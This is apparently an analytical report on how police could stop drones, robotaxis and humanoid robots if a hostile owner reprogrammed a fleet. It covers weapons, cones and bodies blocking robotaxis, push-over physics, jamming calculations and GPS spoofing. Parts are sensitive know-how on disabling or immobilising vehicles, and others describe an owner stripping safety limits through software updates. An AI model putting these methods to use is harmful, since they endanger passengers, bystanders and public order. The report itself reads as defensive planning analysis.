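A net stops a drone by tangling its rotors, so it does not need to break anything. Rem870 tested three kinds of shotgun shell that spread weighted threads in the air and found them effective only up to 30 metres. Beyond that they flew unpredictably, and some drones cut through the thread. A larger drone can carry a net much further and catch a smaller one in flight, but it has to fly close to its target. Tokyo's police set up a unit to do this in 2015. Some companies are trying to make shotgun rounds safer for bystanders. Slow Shot, an American firm, claimed effective hits at up to 40 yards (37 metres) at a US military trial (C-UAS Hub's *Low-collateral counter-drone ammunition tested at Falcon Peak*).

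A gun mounted on a vehicle, with its own sensors and aiming computer, has a much longer range. American soldiers in Poland shot down several drones at 500 to 800 metres in August 2025, and in one case moved from the first target to the second within seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *BLADE cuts down drones at Project Flytrap 4.0*. Over a city, the main problem is where missed shots land. An ordinary rifle bullet can still kill more than a kilometre away, while shotgun pellets lose most of their energy within a few hundred metres.

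Interceptor drones ram their target or explode beside it, and can fly several kilometres to reach it. Ukraine uses them mainly against the Shahed, a large fixed-wing Russian attack drone. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) gives an average success rate above 60 per cent and a price of $3,000 to $5,000 each. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives the same rate, while UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills* quotes President Zelenskyy's figure of 68 per cent. All three success rates come from the Ukrainian side. At 60 per cent, sending a second interceptor if the first misses raises the chance of success to 84 per cent.

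Like Shaheds, delivery drones fly fairly straight and level, and they are much slower. But they are also smaller, and they fly low among buildings, where they are harder to track. According to C-UAS Hub's *Ukrainian interceptor drones now down 30% of Russian air targets*, interception depends on quick detection, precise tracking and a skilled pilot. Few police forces have much practice at detecting drones, tracking them or piloting interceptors.

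A laser heats one spot on the drone until the shell burns through or a component fails, which usually takes several seconds. Each shot costs little, but the weapon has to hold its beam on a single target, as NextGen Defense points out, and fog, rain or smoke weakens the beam. Britain's defence ministry says its DragonFire laser can hit a target the size of a pound coin from a kilometre away. Lasers need too much power for people to carry them on patrol. Slayton, writing for the military news site Task & Purpose, reported in April 2026 that the United States had recently deployed laser weapons on its southern border.

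High-power microwave weapons are the only ones here that can disable many drones at once. They send out a strong pulse of radio energy, which produces currents in a drone's wiring that disrupt or burn out its electronics. A jammer only blocks radio signals, so a drone that flies itself can keep flying. A microwave pulse would still disable that drone, according to Army Recognition's *US Army demonstrates Epirus Leonidas electromagnetic weapon to neutralize 49 drones simultaneously*. Epirus (2025), which makes the weapon, says it disabled all 61 drones in an August 2025 demonstration, including 49 with one pulse. The pulse weakens with the square of the distance, so the range is short unless the transmitter is very large. In a city, the pulse could also damage other electronics in the beam.

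| Weapon | Reported result | Range | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rifle | 14% of shots hit a silhouette (Pemčák) | 100 m in the trial | Moving drones are harder, and a hit may not be enough |
| Rifle with computer sight | 67 of 67 targets within three shots (sUAS News) | up to 200 m | Waiting for a good shot |
| Rifle with splitting bullet | 92% success (NSWC Crane) | 50–100 m for a similar round | Seconds to react |
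| Shotgun | Reliable in one instructor's tests (Rem870) | 40 m with lead, 63 m with tungsten | Cannot reach most cruising drones |
| Net shell | Worked at short range (Rem870) | 30 m | Erratic beyond that |
| Interceptor drone | Over 60% against Shaheds (C4ISRNET) | several km | Detection, tracking and pilots |
| Laser | – | about 1 km or more | One target at a time, clear air |
| Microwave weapon | 61 of 61 (Epirus) | short | Size, and effects on other electronics |

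Drones are fragile, but they are easy targets only for people with suitable equipment. Two patrol officers with pistols would have little chance of stopping a drone that flew past at 100 metres. An army unit with computerised sights or a microwave weapon would have an excellent chance if it was already in the right place. The best results against drones come from developers and manufacturers, in demonstrations where the defenders knew that drones were coming.

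### Robotaxis

A car is much easier to hit than a drone, and people have already put robotaxis out of action without military equipment. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, rioters set several Waymo cars on fire and the company suspended its service downtown (CBS News' *San Francisco ICE protests prompt Waymo to curtail robotaxi service*). Waymo thought its cars just happened to be where the protests were and had not been singled out.

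One person can damage a robotaxi. In July 2026 a man climbed onto a Waymo at a busy junction in East Hollywood, lay on its shattered windscreen, then moved to the roof and pulled out components, according to International Business Times Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo, Halting Traffic*. Officers pulled him off and arrested him. He was apparently unarmed, and police with rifles, cutting tools and heavy vehicles could clearly do more damage.

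But these cars were unmodified and standing still. A reprogrammed robotaxi might drive away from a vandal, or at him, and a moving car is hard to stop with a gun. Shooting at an ordinary car may hit the driver or frighten him into stopping, but a robotaxi has no driver. A tyre with a bullet hole can take minutes to go flat, and a car can travel some distance on flat tyres. Spike strips deflate tyres within about half a minute, but someone has to lay them in the car's path. Blocking the road with a lorry is more dependable.

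The sensors are the weakest part of a robotaxi. Waymo's Jaguars have about 40 cameras, radars and lidars with overlapping views, so losing one would not blind the car, though an unmodified vehicle would probably pull over. Tesla uses far fewer sensors, and its main forward cameras sit behind the windscreen, so shattering the glass could leave the car unable to see ahead. A reprogrammed car could still move blind, but it could not follow a road or a target for long.

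### Humanoids and balance

A humanoid is about as easy to hit as a person. The marksmen in Pemčák's study spread their shots by about 10 cm at 100 metres, so on a firing range nearly every shot would hit a target as wide as a human torso. But the robot would feel no pain and lose no blood, so a bullet that missed its battery, computer, motors and wiring might have no effect, although one through a hand could easily leave it unable to grip.

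No published test seems to describe anyone shooting a humanoid, but a four-legged robot has been shot. In March 2024 Massachusetts State Police sent a Boston Dynamics Spot into a house in Barnstable where an armed man was hiding. According to the police, he knocked it over, it stood up, and he knocked it over again and shot it. Three bullets cut off its communications, so the officers steering it could no longer use it.

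Pushing a robot over requires less than shooting it does. A standing robot is roughly an upside-down pendulum, and the largest push it can absorb without taking a step is

J = m d √(g/h)

J is the force of the push multiplied by how long it lasts, in newton-seconds. The robot's mass is m, h is the height of its centre of mass, g is gravity, and d is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the foot. For a 65 kg robot with h at 0.9 metres and d at 12 cm, J is about 26 newton-seconds. A rifle bullet that lodges in the robot delivers 3.4 newton-seconds, so it will not knock the robot down unless it breaks something. An 80 kg person who runs into the robot at 4 metres per second and holds on delivers over 140 newton-seconds.

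Modern robots can withstand more than the formula suggests because they step to catch themselves. *RecoverFormer* (2026) simulated shoves to the Unitree G1, a small 35 kg humanoid, each lasting a tenth of a second. The robot recovered from every shove of up to 100 newtons, or 10 newton-seconds, and from more than 68 per cent of those between 250 and 300 newtons. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) found that a larger simulated robot put out its hands to brace itself when the force reached 300 newtons. Neither result suggests that a humanoid could stay on its feet against a determined police officer.

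Experiments on real robots support this. *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports kick tests on Tiangong 3.0, a 64.5 kg humanoid. When kicked 47 times while standing, the robot stayed up five times and fell and got up by itself 34 times. The other eight kicks triggered a protective shutdown. It fell once in ten kicks while walking. In eleven kicks while running, it fell three times and shut down once. The team did not measure the force of the kicks, so the results for different gaits are not comparable.

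Humanoids have improved most at getting up after a fall. A Tiangong that fell was standing again about 2.6 seconds after it settled on the ground. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) reports that a G1 running its standard software could stand up only from its back on flat ground. In *Test-Time Motion Steering for Perceptive Humanoid Fall Recovery* (2026), the same model stood up from its front in all ten attempts with experimental software. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a G1 got up on a slippery surface with a 2.7 kg load, and kept its balance after its motors lost all power for half a second.

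These robots can still get stuck. In *ROOF* (2026), a G1 stood up in every attempt on open ground, but in only 95 of 150 attempts when placed under boards, boxes, a table and other obstacles. It usually failed when something caught and held a limb. Officers who pushed a robot over would therefore do well to pin or tie it, because it might stand up again within seconds.

Falls at public events are weaker evidence about a robot's strength than they appear. In December 2025, shortly after a Russian humanoid fell on stage, a Tesla Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami knocked some off a table, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that some viewers thought a remote operator had taken off a headset and the robot had copied the movement. If they were right, Optimus fell because its operator stopped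 controlling it, which shows dependence on an operator rather than physical weakness. Companies choose what to demonstrate, so a fall at such an event is still a sign of an immature product, but research robots now recover from much rougher treatment.

### Clearing a street

A disabled machine can still block the way. A single damaged Waymo in East Hollywood completely stopped traffic on Sunset Boulevard. If police disabled 100 robotaxis on a district's main roads, and a tow truck needed 45 minutes to remove each one and return, ten trucks would need seven and a half hours to clear the roads. Shooting out the tyres could therefore help an owner who wanted to cause delay.

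Humanoids are easier to move, since two people can carry one that has shut down. But an officer who pushes over a working robot has to stay with it or find a way to keep it down. The officer could disable it by removing the battery, if they knew how and the robot's arms were not in the way. A fallen drone is rarely an obstacle.

Fire makes the work slower and more dangerous. If a bullet or a crash damages a lithium-ion cell, the cell can short-circuit and heat up until it releases burning gas, which heats the cells around it. Firefighters cannot easily reach the source of the heat inside the sealed battery, which can catch fire again hours or days after it seems to be out. During the protests of June 2025, the Los Angeles police warned that the burning cars were giving off toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride.

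The danger from a battery fire grows with the size of the battery, so robotaxis are the worst case, but even a small fire can be dangerous at close quarters. In the Third Assault Brigade's test, the one drone that Isegoria describes an anti-drone round bringing down crashed in flames and barely missed the shooter. A burning car is much harder to put out. Tesla's guidance for firefighters on one of its cars recommends 11,000 to 30,000 litres of water to cool a burning battery, while a fire engine typically carries 2,000 to 4,000 litres. Fifty burning robotaxis could need more than half a million litres, so police who want to reopen a road quickly have good reason to tow the cars rather than shoot or burn them.

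## Programmed to stop for people and to follow known routes

Police may be able to stop a robotaxi without damaging it. An unmodified one stops for a person standing in front of it, and people have held cars in place for minutes with traffic cones or their own bodies. The sceptic's fifth premise, that the machines move predictably, depends on this behaviour and on routes that outsiders can learn in advance. Both come mainly from software, which the fleet's owner controls.

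### How a robotaxi comes to a stop

The car's software repeats the same steps many times a second. It turns the sensor readings into a list of labelled objects, such as pedestrians, cyclists and cones. It then predicts where each object might be over the next few seconds and gives each possibility a probability, since a person on the kerb may stay there or step out. Finally, it scores many paths the car could take. A path scores worse if it risks a collision, breaks a traffic rule or needs harsh braking, and better if it brings the car closer to its destination. If every path forward scores worse than standing still, the car stops.

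The car stops for a person because its software predicts a possible collision. Cones also block the car, even though it could easily flatten them, because they mark a lane as closed and the software gives any path between them a poor score. If cones surround the car, it has no acceptable path.

The maker has good reason to prefer a needless stop to a collision. Suppose that driving on has a probability p of hitting someone, that the company assigns a cost H to hitting them, and that a needless stop costs D. Driving on then has an expected cost of pH. Stopping costs D only if nobody was in danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p)D. Stopping is cheaper when

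p > D / (D + H)

If a collision counts as 100,000 times worse than a delay, the car should stop whenever the chance of a collision is above about 1 in 100,000. Nearly all the stops at that level of risk will be unnecessary.

Those numbers are invented, and real software weighs many more factors, but Waymo has described something similar. After one of its cars hit a utility pole in Phoenix in May 2024, the company said its software had given the pole too low a damage score, and it recalled 672 cars. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), covers outdated versions of both the software and the map.

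False stops can cause crashes. In October 2020 a Waymo in Chandler, Arizona, braked hard for no apparent reason and a pickup truck clipped it, according to Phoenix New Times' *Angry Residents, Abrupt Stops*. But the law usually blames the driver behind. In August 2026 Denver police cited a driver for following too closely after he or she rear-ended a car and pushed it into a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian (Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Hitting a pedestrian can have far worse consequences for a company. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a woman along the road. Cruise had allegedly misled regulators about how serious the crash was, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

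A robotaxi cannot always stop in time, even if its software strongly favours stopping. In January 2026 a child ran out from behind a parked SUV in Santa Monica and a Waymo robotaxi hit them. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026)), which would have removed about seven-eighths of its kinetic energy.

### Cones, eggs and trapped passengers

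In July 2023 the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel showed on TikTok that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a Waymo or Cruise car. According to KQED, activists disabled many robotaxis this way. Fortune (2023) reported that the group was campaigning against a plan to let both companies expand.

Later cases involved passengers. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift it and shouted that he wanted to kill the three people inside. The car stayed still for about six minutes and drove off only after bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him and led him to move away. The *New York Times* checked the passengers' account against a police report, and The Star republished its article in full as *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026).

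During the attack, Waymo's support staff told the passengers they would not direct the car away while someone stood near it. They gave the same answer in May, when one man reportedly kept a car still by gripping its bumper while he and another man smashed the windows. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026) takes this from a single *San Francisco Chronicle* report. The refusals sound like company policy, which Waymo could change faster than its software.

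Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that its cars can manoeuvre evasively, honk and play a warning that someone is calling the police (*After man tries to drive off in a Waymo*, 2025), but none of this freed the car in January.

The best-documented campaign by one person took place in Denver, where Waymo began driverless service in September 2026. A man with a ponytail would stop his Toyota in front of a Waymo, put cones around it and throw eggs at it. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* summarises the police report, which the *Denver Post* obtained. A Waymo investigator told the detective on the case that there had been about 30 attacks, according to the passage quoted in Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. Sometimes the man threw the eggs without leaving his car. Prosecutors said that no crime had occurred because the eggs did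 no damage, but according to Attack of the Fanboy they later began collecting evidence of possible damage. San Francisco prosecutors were stricter in 2025, when they charged a man with four counts of vandalism against Waymos (San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025)).

Police officers can trap cars as the man with the cones did, but he trapped one at a time, and Waymo had more than 100 in Denver. Standing in front of each car would take about as many people as there were cars, so officers would do better to block junctions.

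Waymo also depends on the police to get its cars moving again. In 2025 a crowd in San Francisco's Marina District climbed on one Waymo, and at one point three of the company's cars were stalled. *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco as people climb* (Wang, 2025) reports that officers cleared people away so the blocked car could drive on. A company at odds with the government could not count on that help, and any hostile crowd could then hold its unmodified cars for as long as it liked.

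### Cars that failed to stop

Unmodified robotaxis also drive past barriers that should stop them. In September 2026 an empty Waymo passed barricades and a stop sign and rolled slowly into a Denver street market while vendors were setting up. Staff on foot had to guide it out (Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened when a driverless Waymo drove into a Denver farmers market?* (2026)). Between 2022 and 2024 Waymos had at least seven low-speed crashes because their software sometimes missed chains, gates and other thin barriers, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

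In May 2026 seven Waymos near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes where people were working. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes this to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Cones are therefore one of several factors the software weighs, and others can outweigh them. A passenger quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* said that his car sped up as it approached the construction zone.

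Waymo faced a similar trade-off with school buses. It had designed its cars not to hold up buses, and some stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but then drove on too early (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

The most relevant failures involve police officers. The California Highway Patrol sometimes slows a freeway by weaving a patrol car across every lane with its lights on. A Waymo tried to drive past one of these rolling roadblocks, but the officers held it back (Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). In another case, a Waymo obeyed an officer directing traffic by hand, then lost sight of the officer and collided with another vehicle (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo finished an update for hand signals in November 2026.

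A police commander should therefore expect cones, gestures and flashing lights to stop most, but not all, unmodified robotaxis. A parked lorry is more dependable because it blocks the road even if the software misidentifies it.

### Drones and humanoids near people

Delivery drones avoid people mainly by staying high above them. Before lowering its parcel, a drone uses its cameras to check that the spot is clear of people, animals and obstacles. If the spot is blocked, the drone waits, and if it stays blocked, the drone flies home with the parcel. A person standing in the garden can therefore prevent a delivery but can't hold the drone in place the way a pedestrian can hold a robotaxi.

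In the United States, the FAA's general rules for small drones let the heavier categories fly over people only if a hit would transfer no more energy than a rigid object carrying about 15 or 34 joules, depending on the category. The illustrative 20 kg drone carries about 6,000 joules at cruising speed. Delivery companies therefore need separate approvals, which come with conditions on where and how they fly. The drones must also keep away from crewed aircraft. ASTM F3442, an industry standard for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft, sets a target separation for small drones of at least 610 metres horizontally or 76 metres vertically.

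For humanoids, the nearest established rules come from factory robots. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization, limits how hard a robot may press on a person. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, took over much of this material. The limits are based on the point at which contact starts to hurt, which varies by body part, and they allow 140 newtons on the chest and 65 on the face. A push of 140 newtons is about the weight of a 14 kg object, so a humanoid that kept to the limit could not hold back a police officer who wanted to get past.

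The standards also allow a robot to work faster or with more force if it stops before anyone can reach it. In simplified form, the distance it needs is

S = v(t + s) + ut + b

Here v is the person's walking speed, t the time the robot takes to react, s the time it then takes to stop, u its own speed and b the distance it covers while stopping. The standards generally assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. A humanoid walking at 1 metre per second that needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.5 seconds to stop would cover 0.25 metres while stopping. S would then be about 1.3 metres, before any allowance for sensor errors, so an officer could halt the robot by walking up to it.

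Emergency stops are harder to design for a humanoid than for a robot arm. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must override everything else the machine is doing and cut power to its motors, either at once or after a controlled halt. An arm bolted to the floor can lock its brakes and stay put, but a standing humanoid that loses power may fall onto someone. ISO began work in 2025 on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. Meanwhile, some companies keep people away from the robots. Agility Robotics' Digit, one of the first humanoids to do paid warehouse work, has mostly worked in areas closed to staff.

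### What police can learn in advance

A robotaxi company publishes a map of its service area, the streets where it offers rides. Waymo surveys these streets in advance. Denverite's *What to do if you get in a crash with a Waymo* (2025) found its cars mapping Denver with human drivers in October 2025, eleven months before driverless service began. Regulators can narrow the area further. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide, so an unmodified Waymo would now have to reach a ministry by ordinary streets. Police can learn from the map which streets a car might use, but they can't predict its exact route, which depends on traffic and where passengers want to go.

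Regulators approve the area where a drone company may fly, and its launch sites are fixed. A commander who marks the sites on a map and draws a circle around each one to show the drones' range can see which sites could send a drone to a given building. A Zipline P2 flying at 76 km/h would take less than 13 minutes to cover the 16 kilometres to the edge of its circle.

Remote ID helps officers once a drone is in the air. This FAA rule, enforced since March 2024, requires most drones to broadcast an identifying number, their position, height and speed, and the position of the control station, about once a second over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Nearby phones can pick up the signal, and dedicated receivers can pick it up from further away. If the signal carries for a kilometre, officers would have about 47 seconds' warning of a P2 approaching at its typical speed. The control station's position can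 lead officers to the pilot of a hobby drone, but for a delivery drone it would probably lead them to a company operations centre whose address they already have.

| What police know | What they can infer | What new software could change |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi service area | Which streets the cars can use | The boundary, though cars would drive less reliably beyond their map |
| Robotaxi depots | Where most cars must return to charge | When cars return, but not where the depots are |
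| Drone launch sites and range | Which buildings a site can reach, and how soon | Routes, but not the sites and hardly the range |
| Remote ID | Which drones are nearby and who operates them | The broadcast itself |
| Humanoids' workplaces | Where the robots start, and where their chargers are | Where they walk, within the limits of the battery |

Humanoids have no public equivalent of a robotaxi's service map or a drone's Remote ID, but police who know which warehouse a robot works in can estimate how far it could walk in an hour.

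### What the owner could change

The software limits on all three kinds of machine protect the public only while the owner leaves them in place. The company chooses H in the formula for stopping, and if it set H so that a collision counted as only ten times worse than a delay, the car would drive on until the risk of hitting someone reached about 9 per cent. A reprogrammed car would look like an unmodified one, so an officer who stepped in front of it would be relying on limits that might have been removed. After the first collision, police would have to treat every car in the fleet as dangerous.

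Owners already adjust this behaviour. According to the local news site SFist, Waymo's cars drive somewhat more aggressively and more like humans than when they first appeared in San Francisco. Waymo can also update every car quickly because it owns them all. When one of its cars drove into a flooded road in April 2026, the company restricted where the fleet could drive and sent out an interim update the same day (Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026)).

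Waymo's lasting repairs have taken longer. After the seven cars drove between cones on 18 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving, and on 16 June it began installing a permanent fix, which all its driverless cars had by 29 June. By November it was again recalling cars over closed freeway lanes. Most of the school bus violations that regulators are now investigating also happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. A hostile owner could accept far more mistakes than Waymo does, but he would still need the cars to go where he sent them.

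Maps would limit a reprogrammed fleet mainly outside its service area, where a Waymo would have less information about lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. But a coup or siege would probably take place in the centre of a large city, which robotaxi companies map first. Tesla's cars would be even less limited, because they don't rely as much on detailed maps.

The update would not change the car's sensors. A car that missed a chain across a driveway before the update would probably still miss it, and its cameras still couldn't see through a lorry. The owner would also lack suitable training data, because modern driving software learns much of its behaviour from recorded driving, in which cars almost never push through a crowd or chase anyone. Changing how the software scores a collision may be quick, but its predictions would become less reliable once people started running away from the car or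 attacking it. The owner could use simulation to prepare for this, but could hardly test the result on public streets without someone noticing.

Separate safety systems would add to the work of reprogramming. Waymo has described a backup computer and an independent collision-avoidance system in its cars, and an owner would have to change those as well. If a humanoid has an emergency button wired directly to its motor power, no software update can disable it, and someone would have to open every robot to remove it. A stop command sent by radio gives less protection, because the robot's own software may have to act on it.

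The FAA requires manufacturers to make a drone's Remote ID broadcast resistant to tampering and to prevent the drone from taking off if the broadcast is not working. These rules are a reasonable defence against customers but a much weaker one against the manufacturer, which wrote the software. A drone that stopped broadcasting would look suspicious and would still be visible to radar, but few police forces have radar that can track small drones across a city.

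### Machines already inside the city

Predictable routes also help the owner, because they run through places a government would want to defend. Robotaxis drive past ministries all day, whereas an invading army has to cross a border and a group of armed men driving towards a ministry may attract attention. In Los Angeles, a Waymo carrying passengers drove through a police standoff before officers had closed the road (Good Morning America). Police said the car did not affect their tactics, and Waymo said it was there for no more than 15 seconds.

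If 100 robotaxis were evenly spaced over 200 square kilometres, about six would be within two kilometres of any building, a drive of at most about five minutes at 25 km/h. Police would also be close to the company's depots, and could block their gates with a few lorries. They can also ask the company to stop a car, but that wouldn't help if the company were the opponent.

The hardest part for police may be knowing when to act. Closing the city centre to robotaxis would work well against an unmodified fleet and fairly well against a reprogrammed one, but every closure based on a mistaken suspicion would strand passengers and cost the company money. Like the car's software, police have to balance false alarms against missed dangers, but their false alarms do far more harm. Police would probably wait until several cars had done something no taxi should do, and by then the rest of the fleet could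 already be in the streets they wanted to close.

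## Radio links, satellite positioning and jamming

Police who can't close the streets in time could try to cut the machines off from the people who run them. The sceptic's fourth premise is that this would be easy, because the machines depend on radio links that defenders can jam. The machines use radio constantly, but some need it much less than others.

### What the machines send and receive

A delivery drone receives commands from its remote pilot over a radio link and uses the same link to report its position, battery level and any faults. Operators often run the link over the mobile phone network, because a drone can soon fly out of range of a single transmitter at its base. The drone also uses satellite signals to work out its position, and it broadcasts its Remote ID. It doesn't have to send live video all the time, since nobody steers it by hand.

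A robotaxi receives trip requests, road closures and software updates over the mobile network, and sends back its position and condition. It needs the network most during remote assistance, when it requests help from human staff, because they have to see through its cameras. In February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they provide remote assistance. Replies came from the self-driving lorry company Aurora (2026) and from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro.

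Waymo's letter to Markey gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff in the Philippines. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in the time it takes a picture to reach the Philippines and a command to come back. That delay would make it dangerous to steer the car from there, but it hardly affects the answer to a question such as whether a lane is closed. Waymo says its staff only advise the car, which can reject their suggestions.

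Tesla gives its staff more control than Waymo does. As a last resort, they can steer a stuck car remotely, but they can take over only at 2 mph or less and can't go faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used it only in training. Neither company could have driven a fleet across a city by remote control with the software it described.

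A humanoid that works by itself needs a link, usually the building's Wi-Fi, only to receive new tasks and report problems. If an engineer is controlling its movements, it has to send video and receive commands continuously, so even a short interruption matters.

### What each machine does when its link fails

Operators decide in advance what a machine should do if it loses its radio connection, which is called its lost-link behaviour. Waymo's letter to Markey says its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Waymo (2024) tells emergency services in its guide that a car can reach a safe stop without human help. Zoox says its vehicles can operate fully without a connection to remote staff, and Nuro says its cars come to a "safe state" after a total loss of connection.

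Motional's cars make a controlled stop when communications fail. The company says it does this "out of an abundance of caution" and because it wants to know what its fleet is doing. It also says the cars can still operate safely without communications. If that is right, the stop is a policy that an owner could change.

All these companies were defending their safety record to a senator, so they had good reason to stress how well their cars cope alone. Waymo's account has some outside support, since the company reports that the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that the system met an industry definition that excludes remote driving. But the audit did not test how a car behaves under jamming.

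A drone can't pull over if it loses its command link, so it needs a more detailed plan. The FAA's airworthiness criteria for one drone require it to carry out a predetermined action automatically, which the manufacturer must state in the flight manual. The usual choices are to continue the flight, return to base or land.

A drone has fewer options if it also loses its satellite position. A manual for aircraft from DroneUp, an American delivery company, lists electromagnetic interference among the possible causes of this double failure. The drone lands at once, drifting with the wind because it cannot hold its position over the ground, and a parachute may open if it hits something. Another page of the manual, Lamprecht's *Loss of RPIC Control Station Connectivity*, covers failures at the pilot's end, such as a tablet losing its internet connection, and rates the danger as minor.

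Other operators describe their responses to faults in general. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* explains that a drone can return to its base or land slowly, preferably among trees or in a field. According to Zipline's *What is happening when a pod or drone lands by parachute?*, a drone that fails a safety check flies to the nearest dock or comes down by parachute. Zipline also describes a flight in which a drone with motor trouble automatically deployed its parachute while its remote pilot watched and alerted the ground team. Evidently the drone did not need its link to the pilot to come down, although the link helped with recovery.

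Four-legged and humanoid robots often stop when they lose contact with their controller. Boston Dynamics' Spot, for instance, has a software emergency stop that requires regular signals from the operator's device. If the signals cease, the robot sits down and cuts power to its motors. This protects people from an unsupervised robot, but it would also let a jammer disable an unmodified Spot. An owner with access to the software could remove the check.

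### Why distance matters to a jammer

A jammer does not have to destroy a link or understand what it carries. It only has to put enough noise into the receiver to hide the signal. The standard textbook ratio is

J/S = (PjGj / PsGs) × (Ds/Dj)²

J and S are the powers of the jamming signal and the genuine signal at the receiver. Pj and Ps are the powers at which the jammer and the genuine transmitter transmit. Gj and Gs are their antenna gains, which measure how strongly each antenna concentrates its power towards the receiver. Dj and Ds are their distances from the receiver.

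The distances are squared because radio power spreads over a sphere, whose area grows with the square of its radius. The formula applies when nothing blocks either signal, both use the same frequencies, and the receiver's antenna picks up both signals equally well.

Suppose a pilot's transmitter is 2 km from a drone, a jammer is 200 metres from it, and both have the same effective power (transmitter power multiplied by antenna gain). The jammer is ten times closer, so its signal at the drone is 100 times stronger than the pilot's. If they swapped places, the pilot's signal would be 100 times stronger than the jammer's.

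A good digital link can work even when the noise is stronger than the signal, because the transmitter spreads its message over a wide band of frequencies in a pattern that the receiver is also programmed to use. If the link in this example can withstand jamming ten times stronger than the signal, the jammer has to be within about 630 metres of the drone to break the link.

A mobile network is harder to jam from a distance because its masts are powerful and close together. Suppose a mast 300 metres from a robotaxi has 40 times the effective power of a jammer 200 metres away. The jammer's signal reaches the car at about one-eighteenth the strength of the mast's, so the car should stay connected. If the jammer moves to within 20 metres, its signal is more than five times as strong as the mast's. Police could therefore cut off one nearby car much more easily than a fleet spread across a district.

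Robots inside their owner's building have a similar advantage. If a robot is 10 metres from a Wi-Fi router and 200 metres from an equally powerful jammer in the street, the router's signal reaches it 400 times stronger than the jamming, even before the walls weaken the jamming further. Police would do better to cut the building's electricity, although an owner with a generator could keep both the routers and the robots running.

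Jamming also has to reach the receiver, which may not be on the machine. Police have to overwhelm the drone's own receiver to block a pilot's commands. If the drone sends video back over the mobile network, blocking it means overwhelming the mast, which also serves other phones in the neighbourhood.

### Satellite signals and spoofing

Satellite positioning is much easier to jam than a nearby control link because its signals are far weaker. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their signals reach the ground at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A one-watt control transmitter 2 km away delivers about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts to a simple antenna at Wi-Fi frequencies, roughly 250,000 times as much.

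The GPS signal is tens of times weaker than the noise from a receiver's own electronics. The receiver can detect it only by searching for a known code and adding up many repetitions. In the formula, a satellite has an effective power of about 500 watts and a distance (Ds) of 20,200 km. The signal from a jammer 1 km away with an effective power of one watt is around 800,000 times stronger, far more than an ordinary receiver can tolerate. Buildings and hills can protect a receiver on the ground, but a drone at 100 metres usually has a clear line to the jammer.

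Without satellites, a drone can estimate its position by adding up its movements, but the errors grow quickly. If its measured acceleration is off by only 0.01 metres per second squared, the estimate is wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. A drone can correct these errors by matching camera images of the ground below with stored images. Drones not built to do this would need suitable cameras, maps and software, and perhaps a better computer.

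Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A GPS receiver works out its position from differences in the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. A spoofer imitates those signals with slightly different timing, so the receiver calculates the wrong position. The receiver may not detect a fault, whereas a jammed receiver usually detects that it has lost the satellites, which allows the drone to begin its emergency procedure.

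In 2013 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys used false GPS signals to steer a 65-metre yacht off course, with the owner's consent. No alarm sounded, and the yacht appeared to the crew to be on course. A drone is harder to spoof if it compares its satellite position with data from its cameras and motion sensors. Since 2025, civilian receivers with the right software have also been able to authenticate signals from Europe's Galileo satellites.

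Robotaxis depend on satellites much less than drones do. A Waymo finds its exact position from its sensors and map, because tall buildings make GPS unreliable in city centres even when nobody is jamming it. Humanoids mostly work indoors, where satellite signals are too weak to guide them. Jamming satellite signals would therefore be a serious threat to drones but a small one to robotaxis and humanoids.

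### The San Francisco power cut

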